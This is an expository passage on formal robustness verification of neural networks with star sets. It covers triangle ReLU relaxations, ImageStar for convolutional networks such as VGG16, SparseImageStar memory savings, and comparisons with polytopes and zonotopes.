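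The program makes β a new predicate variable and replaces x with cᵢ + Vᵢα. The predicate gets three new rows:

- −β ≤ 0
- Vᵢα − β ≤ −cᵢ
- −(u/(u − l))Vᵢα + β ≤ u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l)

Then the program sets cᵢ and the row Vᵢ to zero, as it does for a neuron that is off, and adds a column to V with a 1 in row i and 0 everywhere else, so the neuron's output is now β. For every α, the actual output max(0, x) satisfies all three inequalities, so the new star set contains every actual output of the layer.

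The 2019 paper's listing of this algorithm has a mistake in the third row, where it gives the right-hand side as ul(1 − cᵢ)/(u − l). The paper's text and a comment on the same line state the inequality for β correctly. In a worked example in the 2020 paper on ImageStars, Tran and colleagues relax a neuron with the value −1 + α and the range [−3, 1], and get β ≤ 0.5 + 0.25α, which agrees with the row above. The misprinted version would give β ≤ −1.5 + 0.25α. Since α is at most 2, this would force β ≤ −1, which contradicts β ≥ 0 and makes the star set empty. An empty set never overlaps the unsafe region, so a program that copied the listing could "prove" a false property. The same thing happens with the small network from the first section.

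The triangle depends on l and u, so errors in the range matter more than they did for splits. A range that is too wide gives a larger triangle that contains the correct one, so the result stays sound but the set is bigger. A range that is too narrow still loses real outputs. Where x is greater than u, the sloping line lies below β = x, so no β satisfies the constraints.

Antal and colleagues relax the leaky ReLU in the same way, with a triangle whose corners are (l, γl), (0, 0) and (u, u). They also treat neurons with unbounded ranges. With no lower limit, the upper side of the triangle becomes β ≤ u, and with no upper limit, it becomes β ≤ x − l. With neither limit, only the two lower sides remain.

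### One star set with more variables

Each unstable neuron adds one predicate variable and three inequalities. If the input set has m variables and p inequalities, the output star set of a network with N neurons has at most m + N variables and p + 3N inequalities. For an ACAS Xu network, these bounds are 305 variables and 910 inequalities. The exact algorithm never needs more than five variables per star set there, but it may need hundreds of star sets.

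The approximate algorithm solves far fewer linear programs than the exact one, though each is larger. The programs get slower to solve toward the end of a network, because each layer adds constraints. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so finding all the ranges takes at most 600 programs. The exact algorithm solves up to 42,100 for the last layer alone when it checks φ3 on N2_8. The approximate algorithm proved that property in 7.47 seconds on one core, and the exact one took 790.07.

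Relaxing one neuron doesn't affect the ranges of the others in the same layer. Every α that the predicate allowed before still has at least one allowed β, so the new rows remove no value of α. A program can therefore compute all the ranges of a layer once, right after the affine map, and in parallel. A split, however, shrinks the set of allowed α and can make other neurons stable.

### The small network with triangles

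In the small network, both z1 and z2 range over [−2, 2], so u/(u − l) is ½ and the right-hand side of the third row is 1. The predicate has the variables α1, α2, β1 and β2. Its ten inequalities are the four of the input box and these six:

| Neuron | Output at least 0 | Output at least the neuron's value | Sloping side |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | −β1 ≤ 0 | α1 + α2 − β1 ≤ 0 | −½α1 − ½α2 + β1 ≤ 1 |
| z2 | −β2 ≤ 0 | α1 − α2 − β2 ≤ 0 | −½α1 + ½α2 + β2 ≤ 1 |

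The output is y = β1 + β2. Adding the two sloping sides gives y ≤ 2 + α1, which is at most 3, and the point α = (1, 0) with β1 = β2 = 1.5 reaches that value. So the star set gives y the range [0, 3], which is tighter than the [0, 4] of interval arithmetic and the [−1, 3] of the usual zonotope method. The real range is [0, 2], so the property y ≤ 2.5 is true, but the approximate star set can't prove it.

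In the plane of (r1, r2), the star set is a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2). Its area is 3.5, while the exact set, a triangle, has area 2.

The answer here is "unknown", which NNV returns whenever an approximate star set overlaps the unsafe region, according to VeriVITAL's documentation. In an approximate star set, α still identifies an input but no longer determines the output. For α = (1, 0), β1 and β2 can each be anywhere in [1, 1.5], so y can be anywhere in [2, 3], but the network's actual output for that input is 2.

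To check for a real counterexample, a verifier can still run the network on the input that the linear program returns. If the limit had been 1.5 instead of 2.5, the input (1, 0) would have been one. It isn't one at 2.5, but that alone doesn't show whether another input violates the property.

The extra points also affect later layers. The neuron z3 = 2.5 − r1 − r2 from the first section is always on, but on the approximate star set it ranges over [−0.5, 2.5]. The program therefore treats it as unstable and adds an unnecessary triangle.

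Suppose the next layer passes r1 and r2 on unchanged and the output is r1 + r2 + r3. In the real network this sum is always 2.5, because r3 = 2.5 − r1 − r2. With the third triangle, the star set gives it the range [2.5, 3]. If the program had treated z3 as always on, r3 would have cancelled the errors in r1 and r2, and the range would have been exact.

### The 2019 test on handwritten digits

Tran and colleagues tested the method on five networks that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images. In one image of the digit one, they allowed every pixel to change by up to δ, and searched, to within 0.0001, for the largest δ at which each method could prove that the network's answer stays the same. The comparison included DeepZ, the zonotope method, and DeepPoly, which uses the sloping side of the triangle but only one of the two lower sides.

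| Network | Hidden layers | Neurons | DeepZ | DeepPoly | Approximate star set | Exact star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | at least 0.0058 |
| N2 | 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | timeout |
| N3 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | timeout |
| N4 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | timeout |
| N5 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | timeout |

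The approximate star set could verify N2 and N3 under disturbances about 6% larger than DeepPoly could, and 16% and 24% larger, respectively, than DeepZ could. All three methods gave the same result on the networks with one hidden layer. In those networks, each hidden neuron's value before activation is an affine function of a box of inputs, so all three methods start from exact ranges and can differ only in the shape of their relaxations of that one layer. Any such difference was too small for the search to detect.

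Comparison with the exact method on N1 shows that the triangle relaxation falls short by at least 17%. The full gap is unknown because the exact method ran out of memory above 0.0058. On the other four networks, the exact method didn't finish within the one-hour limit.

These numbers are small. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0101 is less than three of the 255 steps between black and white. They also come from a single image, and the versions of DeepZ and DeepPoly in the test were ones that Tran and colleagues had written themselves. (The paper calls the results upper bounds on robustness. They are lower bounds, because the network may well withstand larger disturbances than a method can prove.)

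### The limit on one triangle per neuron

The triangle is older than its use in star sets, and Antal and colleagues trace it to Planet, a verifier from 2017. The standard linear relaxation of a ReLU network is one linear program for the whole network. It has a variable for each input and for each neuron's value before and after the ReLU, equations for the affine maps, and the three triangle inequalities for each unstable neuron. The small network needs seven variables and three equations, counting y.

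A star set is the same linear program with most of its variables eliminated. It stores z1, z2 and y as affine functions of α and β, so it needs no separate variables or equations for them. If both versions use the same ranges [l, u], they have the same solutions and the same largest y, here 3. As with exact star sets, a verifier can reuse the set to check other properties.

Because of this equivalence, a general result about linear relaxations also applies to approximate star sets. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues brought all the LP-based verifiers they knew of into one framework. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds this framework allows for ReLU networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR, a set of small color photographs. They compared these bounds with those of existing, faster verifiers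 and with PGD (projected gradient descent), an attack that searches for an input the network gets wrong.

In some cases, the attack finds no error and the verifier finds no proof. The best bounds in the framework did little to reduce the number of these cases, so Salman and colleagues suggest that this whole class of methods has an inherent barrier. An approximate star set whose ranges come from linear programs is already near the best the class can do, so solving more or better linear programs should bring only modest gains. The 6% improvement over DeepPoly is consistent with this.

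In the small network, the bound is still 3 even though the ranges of z1 and z2 are exact, because each triangle relaxes one neuron without accounting for the other. Antal and colleagues describe the triangle as the tightest possible relaxation of the ReLU, which is true for a single neuron when only its range is known.

At least two methods get past the barrier without splitting, both by adding rows to the predicate. One method relaxes several neurons together. The output y is a convex function of the input and equals 1 + α1 at all four corners of the square, so it can't exceed 1 + α1 anywhere inside. Adding the single row β1 + β2 − α1 ≤ 1 lowers the bound on y from 3 to 2, its exact maximum. Such rows are difficult to find for larger groups of neurons, and Antal and colleagues note that these methods often need exponentially many constraints.

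The other way still treats one neuron at a time but uses more information about it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives the tightest relaxation of a neuron together with the affine function that feeds it and the ranges of that function's inputs. In the small network, r1 is max(0, α1 + α2), and α1 is at most 1, so r1 ≤ 1 + α2. Similarly, r2 ≤ 1 − α2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2 again. The ordinary triangle can't produce these inequalities because it uses only the range of the sum α1 + α2, not the separate ranges of α1 and α2.

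*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) reports a third approach, which combines zonotopes with a dual formulation of the verification problem. On networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was tighter and faster than the linear relaxation. The barrier therefore applies only to one family of relaxations, though a large one that includes star sets with plain triangles.

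### Relaxed star sets

For large networks even the approximate algorithm can be too slow, because it still solves linear programs to find the ranges. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) studied networks that label every pixel of an image. NNV's relaxed method solves linear programs for only some of the neurons and uses quick estimates for the rest.

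The relaxation factor controls how many neurons' ranges NNV estimates instead of computing with linear programs. At 0, it uses linear programs for all the ranges, which is the ordinary approximate method. At 1, it uses only estimates. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* states that the relaxed set contains the approximate set, which contains the exact one. This follows from the shape of the triangles, since widening a range always gives a triangle that contains the original one.

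In the small network, the difference appears only at z3. The first layer's inputs form a box, so the quick estimate gives the exact ranges of z1 and z2. For z3, the estimate uses only the fact that β1 and β2 each lie in [0, 2].

| Method for the range of z3 | Range of z3 | Area of the triangle | Range of r1 + r2 + r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick estimate | [−1.5, 2.5] | 1.875 | [2.5, 3.625] |
| Linear programs on the approximate star set | [−0.5, 2.5] | 0.625 | [2.5, 3] |
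| Exact star sets | [0.5, 2.5] | no triangle | exactly 2.5 |

The area of a neuron's triangle is ½ × |l| × u, so the quick estimate of l and u is enough to calculate it. This suggests one way to choose which neurons get a linear program. A neuron with the estimated range [−0.01, 5] has a triangle of area 0.025, and a tighter range can't reduce it much. A neuron with the range [−3, 3] has a triangle of area 4.5, so a linear program may be worthwhile.

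The example in VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, a page of NNV's documentation, uses a relaxation factor of 0.5 and allows each pixel to change by 0.005. The page warns that even the relaxed method may be too slow for networks that label full street scenes, and recommends conformal prediction for them. This statistical method gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof.

### Mixing splits with relaxation

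A program can also split some unstable neurons and relax the others. In the small network, splitting only z1 doubles the number of star sets but doesn't improve the overall bound.

| Neurons split | Star sets | Largest y on each | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| z1 only | 2 | 3 where z1 is on, 2 where it is off | 3 |
| z1 and z2 | 4 | 2, 2, 2 and 0 | 2 |

Where z1 is on, r1 is exactly α1 + α2, but z2 still ranges over [−2, 2]. The triangle relaxation for z2 gives r2 ≤ 1 + ½(α1 − α2), so y ≤ 1 + 1.5α1 + 0.5α2. This bound reaches 3 at the input (1, 1), where z2 and the true r2 are both 0 but the triangle allows r2 = 1, its largest possible error. Splitting only z2 gives the same bound by symmetry.

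The split does help in the half where z1 is off. The bound there is now 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5 without splitting z2. Only the other half needs a second split, so the proof uses three star sets instead of the four that the exact algorithm produces. The reduction can be much larger in bigger networks, because each half proved early would otherwise keep splitting in every later layer.

A program can use a failed proof to choose the next split. It takes the point of the star set with the largest y, reads off its α and runs the network on that input. If the output is unsafe, the program has found a real counterexample and stops. Otherwise it compares each β at that point with the true ReLU output, max(0, x), and splits the neuron with the biggest difference. At the input (1, 1), for example, the star set allows β1 = 2, which is correct, and β2 = 1, which should be 0, so the program splits z2.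 This loop is an example of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which gives Link's work its title.

In the worst case, the program splits every unstable neuron and does the same work as the exact algorithm, but it then gets the exact answer, so the mixed method can be complete.

The order of the splits matters too. Suppose a program relaxes z1 and z2 and then splits z3. The copy where z3 is off needs r1 + r2 ≥ 2.5, which no input produces. But the approximate star set contains such points, including β1 = β2 = 1.5, so an emptiness test doesn't remove the copy. The program would then carry a star set made up entirely of false outputs through the rest of the network. Splitting z1 and z2 first avoids this, because z3 is then on everywhere. Bak's slides list combining splitting with over-approximation as one way to speed up verification, and describe choosing between them as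 the challenge.

Another option is to cut up the input set before the network runs, which VeriVITAL lists among the ways to reduce splitting. Smaller input sets give narrower ranges, and therefore smaller triangles and fewer unstable neurons. Cutting the input square in half in either direction lowers the bound on y from 3 to 8/3, and cutting it into four equal squares lowers the bound to 2.5, just enough to prove the property. This is practical for the two inputs of the small network or the five of ACAS Xu, but halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would give 2⁷⁸⁴ input sets.

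## ImageStar: star sets for convolutional networks

Most of the networks so far were small enough to treat each layer as a matrix. This doesn't work for networks that classify photographs, because their inputs and intermediate results are stacks of images that hold up to millions of numbers, and a single layer written as a matrix can fill several terabytes. In 2020, Tran and colleagues adapted star sets to these networks and named the result ImageStar. NNV still uses star sets for convolutional networks, according to its entry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). In that competition, NNV first searches for a counterexample and computes reachable sets only if it finds none.

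### From vectors to images

An image of height h and width w with nc channels is a block of h × w × nc numbers. A color photograph has three channels, and the images inside a network can have hundreds. An ImageStar consists of an anchor image c, generator images v1 to vm of the same size, and a predicate Cα ≤ d. It contains every image

c + α1v1 + … + αmvm with Cα ≤ d.

The anchor image is the center of the star set, and the generator images are its basis vectors. Flattening each image into a column vector gives an ordinary star set with n = h × w × nc, so the cuts, emptiness tests and range calculations from the earlier sections apply unchanged.

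Tran and colleagues illustrate the method with a 4 × 4 grayscale image. The pixel in row 1, column 2 is 4 plus a disturbance α between −2 and 2, and all the others are fixed. The anchor is the undisturbed image. The only generator has a 1 at the disturbed pixel and 0 everywhere else, and the predicate is −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. The 2 × 2 patch in the top-left corner contains 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, with the 3 directly below the disturbed pixel.

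### Layers that keep the set exact

A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small blocks of weights, for instance 3 × 3 for each input channel. To compute one output pixel, it multiplies each of a filter's weights by the pixel value under it, sums the products and adds a fixed number called the bias. The filter moves across the image, and its output pixels form one channel of the result.

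Each output pixel is thus an affine function of the input image, and superposition holds:

Conv(c + α1v1 + … + αmvm) = Conv(c) + α1Conv₀(v1) + … + αmConv₀(vm).

Conv₀ applies the same filters without the bias. As with any affine map, the bias is added only to the anchor. VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar*, a page of NNV's documentation, uses the same Conv for the anchor and the generators, which is correct only when the bias is zero.

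The small image shows why the bias is applied only to the anchor. Tran and colleagues use a 2 × 2 filter with the weights (1, 1) above (−1, 0) and the bias −1, and move it two pixels at a time. Suppose that the top-left patch has 0 above 2 in its left column and 4 + α at its top right. The output pixel is then 0 + (4 + α) − 2 − 1 = 1 + α. Applying the layer to the anchor gives the 1, and applying the filter without the bias to the generator gives the coefficient of α, which is also 1. With the bias, the generator's entry would be 0, and the disturbance would disappear from this pixel. In the other three patches the generator is 0 everywhere, so the bias would make its output entries −1 and add a disturbance to pixels that the real disturbance can't affect.

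Several other layers work the same way, and none of them changes the predicate.

| Layer | What happens to the anchor | What happens to each generator |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | filters and bias | filters only |
| Average pooling | average of each patch | average of each patch |
| Batch normalization | scale and shift each channel | scale each channel |
| Fully connected | flatten, multiply by W, add b | flatten, multiply by W |

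Average pooling replaces each patch with its mean. In the top-left patch that gives 2.25 + 0.25α, a range of [1.75, 2.75].

Batch normalization subtracts a mean μ from each channel, divides by √(σ² + ε), multiplies by γ and adds β. After training, these values are all fixed, so the layer multiplies a channel by s = γ/√(σ² + ε) and adds β − sμ. During training, μ and σ² depend on the other images in the batch, so the layer isn't affine.

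Some networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. An ImageStar handles these exactly by adding the two anchors and adding the generators that share a coefficient. If one branch has gained new predicate variables, the other branch's generators for those variables are all-zero images.

### Why not flatten the image?

The alternative to ImageStar is to flatten every image and multiply it by the layer's full matrix. Tran and colleagues tested on VGG16 and VGG19, two large classifiers that take color photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 input values. Each network's first convolution has 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 3 weights and produces 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 output values.

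The filters have 1,728 weights and 64 biases. The full matrix has 3,211,264 rows and 150,528 columns, or about 483 billion entries, which take 3.9 terabytes in double precision. Each output pixel depends on at most 27 inputs, so only about 86 million entries are nonzero. Multiplying one flattened image by the full matrix takes about 483 billion multiplications, while a convolution takes about 86 million, more than 5,000 times fewer.

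A sparse matrix, which stores only nonzero entries, would avoid most of the useless multiplications, but it would still need about a gigabyte to store copies of this layer's 1,728 weights. Applying the filters directly also lets a program reuse fast code written for ordinary images. NNV, for example, calls functions from MatConvNet, a MATLAB library for convolutional networks.

### Exact max pooling

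Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch. It isn't affine, because the position of the largest value may depend on α. In the top-left patch of the small image, the output is max(4 + α, 3). The other patches contain only fixed values, so their maxima are fixed.

The exact method makes one ImageStar for each pixel that could be the largest in the patch. A pixel j with the value cⱼ + Vⱼα is the largest if, for every other candidate k,

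(Vₖ − Vⱼ)α ≤ cⱼ − cₖ.

The program adds these rows to the predicate and copies pixel j's entries of the anchor and generators into the output. In the example, this gives two ImageStars:

- For α ≥ −1, the output pixel is 4 + α, which ranges over [3, 6].
- For α ≤ −1, the output pixel is 3. Nothing else in the output depends on α, so this ImageStar contains a single image, although its predicate still allows every α from −2 to −1.

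In max pooling, a 2 × 2 patch can have up to four candidates for the maximum, so a layer with R patches can split one ImageStar into as many as 4ᴿ. VGG's first max-pooling layer has 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 patches, so the method depends on most patches having one pixel that is the maximum for every image in the set.

Tran and colleagues find the candidates with the same quick estimates and linear programs they use for the ranges of neurons. In the top-left patch, 4 + α lies in [2, 6], and the other pixels are 3, 2 and 0. The 2 and the 0 are always below 3, so they drop out without a linear program. Linear programs can settle cases where the ranges overlap. For example, two pixels with the values 4 + α and 3 + α have the ranges [2, 6] and [1, 5], but the first is always larger by 1.

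The published algorithm, like the 2019 algorithm for ReLU layers, can produce empty sets because it finds all candidates before it splits anything. Ties can also add unnecessary sets. After a ReLU layer, many patches contain only zeros, and a program that counted four zeros as four candidates would make four identical copies of the whole set for each such patch.

### Approximate max pooling

The approximate method keeps a single ImageStar. For each patch with more than one candidate, it adds a predicate variable β for the maximum. In the example, β gets the constraints

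β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6,

where 6 is the largest value that any pixel in the patch can take. The output pixel becomes β, so its anchor entry is 0 and a new generator image has a 1 there. The general algorithm in the paper's appendix adds a lower bound for every pixel of the patch, which makes five rows for a 2 × 2 patch. Here the extra rows would be β ≥ 2 and β ≥ 0, both redundant.

The upper bound is loose because it does not depend on α. At α = −2 the true maximum is 3, but β can be as large as 6. The triangle relaxation from the previous section gives a tighter bound, since the maximum can be written with a ReLU as max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). Here a − b = 1 + α, which ranges over [−1, 3], and the sloping side of the triangle gives β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α. This equals the true maximum at both ends of the range and exceeds it by at most 0.75 in between, while the constant bound exceeds it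 by up to 3. The region of possible (α, β) values has area 7.5 under the constant bound and 1.5 under the triangle relaxation. A patch with four candidates would need three such ReLUs, and therefore more variables.

The analysis handles ReLU layers pixel by pixel, with the same splits or triangles it uses for the neurons of an ordinary network. When Tran and colleagues timed it on VGG19, the 16 convolutional layers took 3.5 seconds and the three fully connected layers took 2.7 seconds. The 18 ReLU layers took 75.6 seconds and the five max-pooling layers took 113.9 seconds.

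### The 2020 test on digits

Tran and colleagues trained three convolutional networks, which they call small, medium and large, on MNIST. They took 100 images that the networks classified correctly and applied a "brightening attack", which in this test darkens pixels. Every pixel with a value x of at least d, on a scale from 0 to 255, can take any value between 0 and δx.

This attack turns nearly white pixels nearly black, but the set of images it produces is small. With d = 240, it affects an average of 25 pixels per image, and with δ = 0.015 each of these pixels varies by at most 3.8 gray levels. The ImageStar therefore has about 25 predicate variables, compared with 784 for a disturbance of the whole image.

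The table compares the approximate ImageStar method with the polytope method, DeepPoly, in the easiest and hardest settings. It gives the number of images for which each method proved that the answer stays correct. The times are apparently totals for the 100 images.

| Network | d and δ | Proved by the polytope method | Proved by ImageStar | Polytope time (seconds) | ImageStar time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
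| Small | 250, 0.005 | 86 | 87 | 11 | 16 |
| Small | 240, 0.015 | 65 | 71 | 54 | 119 |
| Medium | 250, 0.005 | 86 | 99 | 214 | 52 |
| Medium | 240, 0.015 | 38 | 88 | 3,148 | 2,462 |
| Large | 250, 0.005 | 90 | 99 | 917 | 67 |
| Large | 240, 0.015 | out of memory | 99 | out of memory | 1,523 |

The difference in proofs was largest on the medium network, 88 against 38. On the large network, ImageStar was on average 16.65 times as fast as the polytope method, counting only the five of the nine settings in which the polytope method didn't run out of memory.

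However, Tran and colleagues had re-implemented both rival methods inside NNV, so the times and memory failures may reflect their code as much as the methods. The zonotope results give some reason to suspect this, because the re-implemented method could not prove a single case. For one image of the digit zero, it took 93 seconds, compared with 0.74 for ImageStar, and its output ranges extended hundreds of units in both directions, while ImageStar's stayed between about −8 and 8.

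The appendix of the extended paper compares ImageStar with an outside tool, ERAN's version of DeepZ, on a CIFAR-10 network from ERAN's collection. The comparison used only the 48 of 100 test images that the network classified correctly. Pixels within δ of the maximum brightness could become brighter.

| δ | Proved by ERAN | Proved by ImageStar | ERAN time (seconds) | ImageStar time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
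| 0.005 | 48 | 48 | 115 | 78 |
| 0.01 | 46 | 47 | 123 | 154 |
| 0.015 | 44 | 46 | 129 | 468 |

Here the zonotope method proved almost as much and took about a quarter of the time at the largest δ. The network and the attack differ from those in the MNIST test, so this doesn't prove that the re-implementation was at fault, but it does make the MNIST result weak evidence about zonotopes in general.

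Newer evidence about the polytope method is also mixed. Tumlin and colleagues compared NNV with a DeepPoly implementation from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, on an MNIST network with skip connections. Both tools proved all 25 test images robust at every disturbance up to 8/255. The MathWorks tool took about 10 seconds at each level, while NNV, using a relaxed star method, took 6 seconds at 1/255 and 35 seconds at 8/255.

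### VGG16 and VGG19

The 2020 paper's best-known result concerns VGG16 and VGG19, which classify photographs into 1,000 categories. *NNV* gives their size as more than 100 million parameters. Tran and colleagues verified sets far smaller than the set of all small disturbances of a photograph, so the result does not prove that the networks withstand such disturbances.

They started with 20 photographs of bell peppers and used DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that makes a network give a wrong answer. Let D be the difference between the attacked image and the original. The set to verify contained the images

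original + (l + δ)D, with 0 ≤ δ ≤ δmax.

Here l is a fixed fraction of the attack, for instance 0.97, and δ is the only predicate variable. The set is a line segment that lies on the line between the original and the attacked image, with the anchor original + lD and the single generator D. The segment is extremely short, since δmax was 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the attack had turned a black pixel white, that pixel would vary within the set by only 255 × 2 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.00005 gray levels, which is too small a difference for an ordinary image file to store.

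On these sets, ImageStar proved robustness for 17 of the 20 VGG16 images at each of l = 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98. For VGG19, it did so for all 20 images at 0.96 and 0.97, and for 19 at 0.98. The polytope method gave the same counts, usually in about the same time. These figures are poor evidence for Tran and colleagues' suggestion that deeper networks may be more robust. The attack is different for each network, so the same l doesn't give equally large disturbances.

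The ImageStar paper also compares exact and approximate ImageStars on a single image of a bell pepper. For VGG16, both methods proved the network robust at every level up to 98.999% of the attack, in about a minute each. For VGG19 at 98%, the exact method found a counterexample, an image that the network labels as a strawberry, while the approximate method could only return "unknown".

Even on segments this short, the exact method could become much slower as the input set grew. For VGG19 at 50% of the attack, doubling δmax from 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ raised the exact method's time from 234 seconds to 1,770, because more pixels changed sign or lost their clear maximum. The approximate method's time rose from 72 seconds to 197. Tran and colleagues write that the size of the input set matters more than anything else, and they suspect that all existing methods, including theirs, handle large networks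 only when the input sets are small.

### How much memory the generators need

The size of the input set also determines the number of generators. After VGG's first convolution, each generator image has 3,211,264 values and takes 25.7 megabytes in double precision.

| Generators | Memory after the first convolution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7 megabytes |
| 100 | 2.6 gigabytes |
| 3,000 | 77 gigabytes |
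| 150,528 | 3.9 terabytes |

The last row is for a disturbance that can change every input value independently, the usual meaning of "all images close to this one". Before the convolution, its generators are single pixels and take 181 gigabytes. After the convolution, each generator contains one column of the layer's full matrix, so together they take 3.9 terabytes, as much as the matrix ImageStar was designed to avoid storing. Applying the filters directly therefore saves memory only when there are far fewer generators than pixels.

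The approximate method can run out of memory even when the input set has few variables, because each undecided pixel adds a generator. Tran and colleagues give the example of VGG19's first ReLU layer, where the generators for 100 undecided pixels require about 2.4 GiB (2.6 GB). Each of these generators contains a single 1 and more than three million zeros.

Generators for disturbed pixels are nearly as sparse at first. One input pixel affects at most nine positions in each channel after the first 3 × 3 convolution, or 576 of the 3,211,264 values. Storing only the nonzero values, with a 4-byte position for each, would shrink the 3.9 terabytes to about one gigabyte. A second 3 × 3 convolution spreads the effect to 25 positions per channel, and later layers leave still fewer zeros. But the images also shrink. After VGG's last max-pooling layer, an image has only 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 values,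 so all 150,528 generators would take 30 gigabytes even without any zeros.

### SparseImageStar

*StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a verification tool that takes advantage of these zeros. The tool's SparseImageStar flattens each generator image into a column and stores the columns as a sparse matrix, in one of two standard formats. COO (coordinate) lists the row, column and value of every nonzero entry. CSR (compressed sparse row) sorts these entries by row, so it needs one pointer per row instead of a row number for every entry. In the 4 × 4 example, only one of the generator's 16 entries is nonzero, so COO stores three numbers.

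Flattening separates neighboring pixels, but a convolution depends on which pixels are neighbors. StarV calculates which pixels are neighbors from their positions in the flattened column, a technique that Tran and colleagues call index shifting. If we number the pixels of the small image row by row from 0, the pixel in row r and column s (also counted from 0) has the number 4r + s. Dividing this number by 4 gives r as the quotient and s as the remainder. Each filter weight maps every pixel to an output pixel at a fixed offset, so a program can calculate where every nonzero value goes without rebuilding the image.

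The savings are clearest on VGG16. In a test that perturbed 20 pixels, SparseImageStar needed at most 38.91 megabytes, compared with 0.59 gigabytes for ordinary ImageStars in both StarV and NNV. Tran and colleagues describe this as 18 times less memory, although the ratio of these figures is about 15. The 0.59 gigabytes is close to the 0.54 gigabytes that the arithmetic above gives for an anchor and 20 generators.

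They then perturbed 200 to 3,000 randomly chosen pixels of a photograph of corn. The table gives times in seconds, with a limit of 12 hours.

| Disturbed pixels | Predicate variables at the output | SparseImageStar (CSR) | SparseImageStar (COO) | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 358 | 643 | 871 | 744 |
| 400 | 642 | 1,089 | 1,543 | 1,355 |
| 1,000 | 1,613 | 2,512 | 4,077 | timeout |
| 3,000 | 4,871 | 7,709 | 17,362 | out of memory |

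The ordinary ImageStars in StarV and NNV ran out of memory in all four tests. The failure at 200 pixels is surprising, because 358 dense generators take only about 9 gigabytes and the computer had 125.7. Working copies or the graphics card's smaller memory may explain it. Of the other tools compared, only β-CROWN, which pushes linear bounds through the network, finished any of the tests. It took 26,782 seconds on the one with 200 pixels. nnenum and β-CROWN ran on a "relufied" version of the network, apparently with ReLUs in place of max pooling.

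The method could finish because it added few variables, as the second column shows. If each disturbed pixel starts with one variable, the case with 3,000 pixels added only 1,871 more in the whole network. VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, so the inputs to nearly all of them kept the same sign over the entire set. The disturbance was only 0.001/255, a thousandth of a gray level. That is still at least 20 times as large as in the 2020 test, and it acts in up to 3,000 independent directions. But 3,000 values are only 2% of the 150,528 in the image, and disturbing all of them would give every linear program at least 150,528 variables, even with sparse storage of the generators.

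The sparse format helps less on small images. When Tran and colleagues repeated the 2020 MNIST test, all versions verified nearly the same number of images.

| Network, with d = 240 and δ = 0.015 | NNV | StarV, ordinary ImageStar | StarV, sparse (CSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Medium | 5.40 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Large | 5.45 | 0.78 | 1.18 |

Times are in seconds. Most of the improvement over NNV appears even with ordinary ImageStars, so it comes more from StarV's implementation than from sparse storage. On the large network, the sparse version is slower than the ordinary one.

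NNV supports star sets for video and graphs. Tumlin and colleagues note that star sets for video use more memory than those for single images, because each added frame makes every generator larger.

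## Star sets compared with halfspace polytopes and zonotopes

Verifiers used halfspace polytopes and zonotopes before star sets, and many still use zonotopes. The three representations differ in which sets they can describe and how much computation each operation takes.

### Which sets each form can describe

Bounded star sets are exactly the polytopes. Every polytope is a star set with center 0 and the identity as its basis matrix. Conversely, a star set consists of the points x for which some α satisfies x = c + Vα and Cα ≤ d. These constraints are linear in x and α, so eliminating α with Fourier–Motzkin elimination leaves a finite list of linear inequalities in x alone, which define a polytope if the star set is bounded.

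Any set that a star set with linear predicates can describe can also be written in halfspace form. The only advantage of star sets is efficiency, which includes the length of the description.

With linear predicates, the intersection and convex hull of two star sets have the explicit formulas given earlier. Kochdumper and Althoff (2020), in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes*, seem to disagree, since they class star sets as non-convex and list no formula for either operation. But they are using the original 2016 definition, which allows any predicate.

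A zonotope is a star set with the predicate −1 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1 for every j. Many polytopes aren't zonotopes, because a zonotope and each of its faces must be symmetric about their own centers. In three or more dimensions, symmetry of the whole set isn't enough. For example, the octahedron is symmetric, but its faces are triangles, so it isn't a zonotope.

*Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) notes that zonotopes are not closed under intersection, which is the limitation that matters most for ReLU networks. In the small network, splitting the diamond at z1 = 0 leaves the triangle with corners (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) as the half where z1 is on. A program that stores only zonotopes has to replace this triangle with a zonotope that contains it. Zonotopes are centrally symmetric, and any centrally symmetric convex set that contains a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area. The triangle has area 4, so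 the zonotope has area at least 8, which is the area of the whole diamond.

For this reason, the exact algorithm can't use zonotopes. A zonotope program can still split the input box into smaller boxes, which are also zonotopes, and run the network on each one.

### What each operation costs

The table compares a halfspace polytope with p inequalities in n dimensions, a zonotope with m generators, and a star set with m basis vectors and p predicate inequalities.

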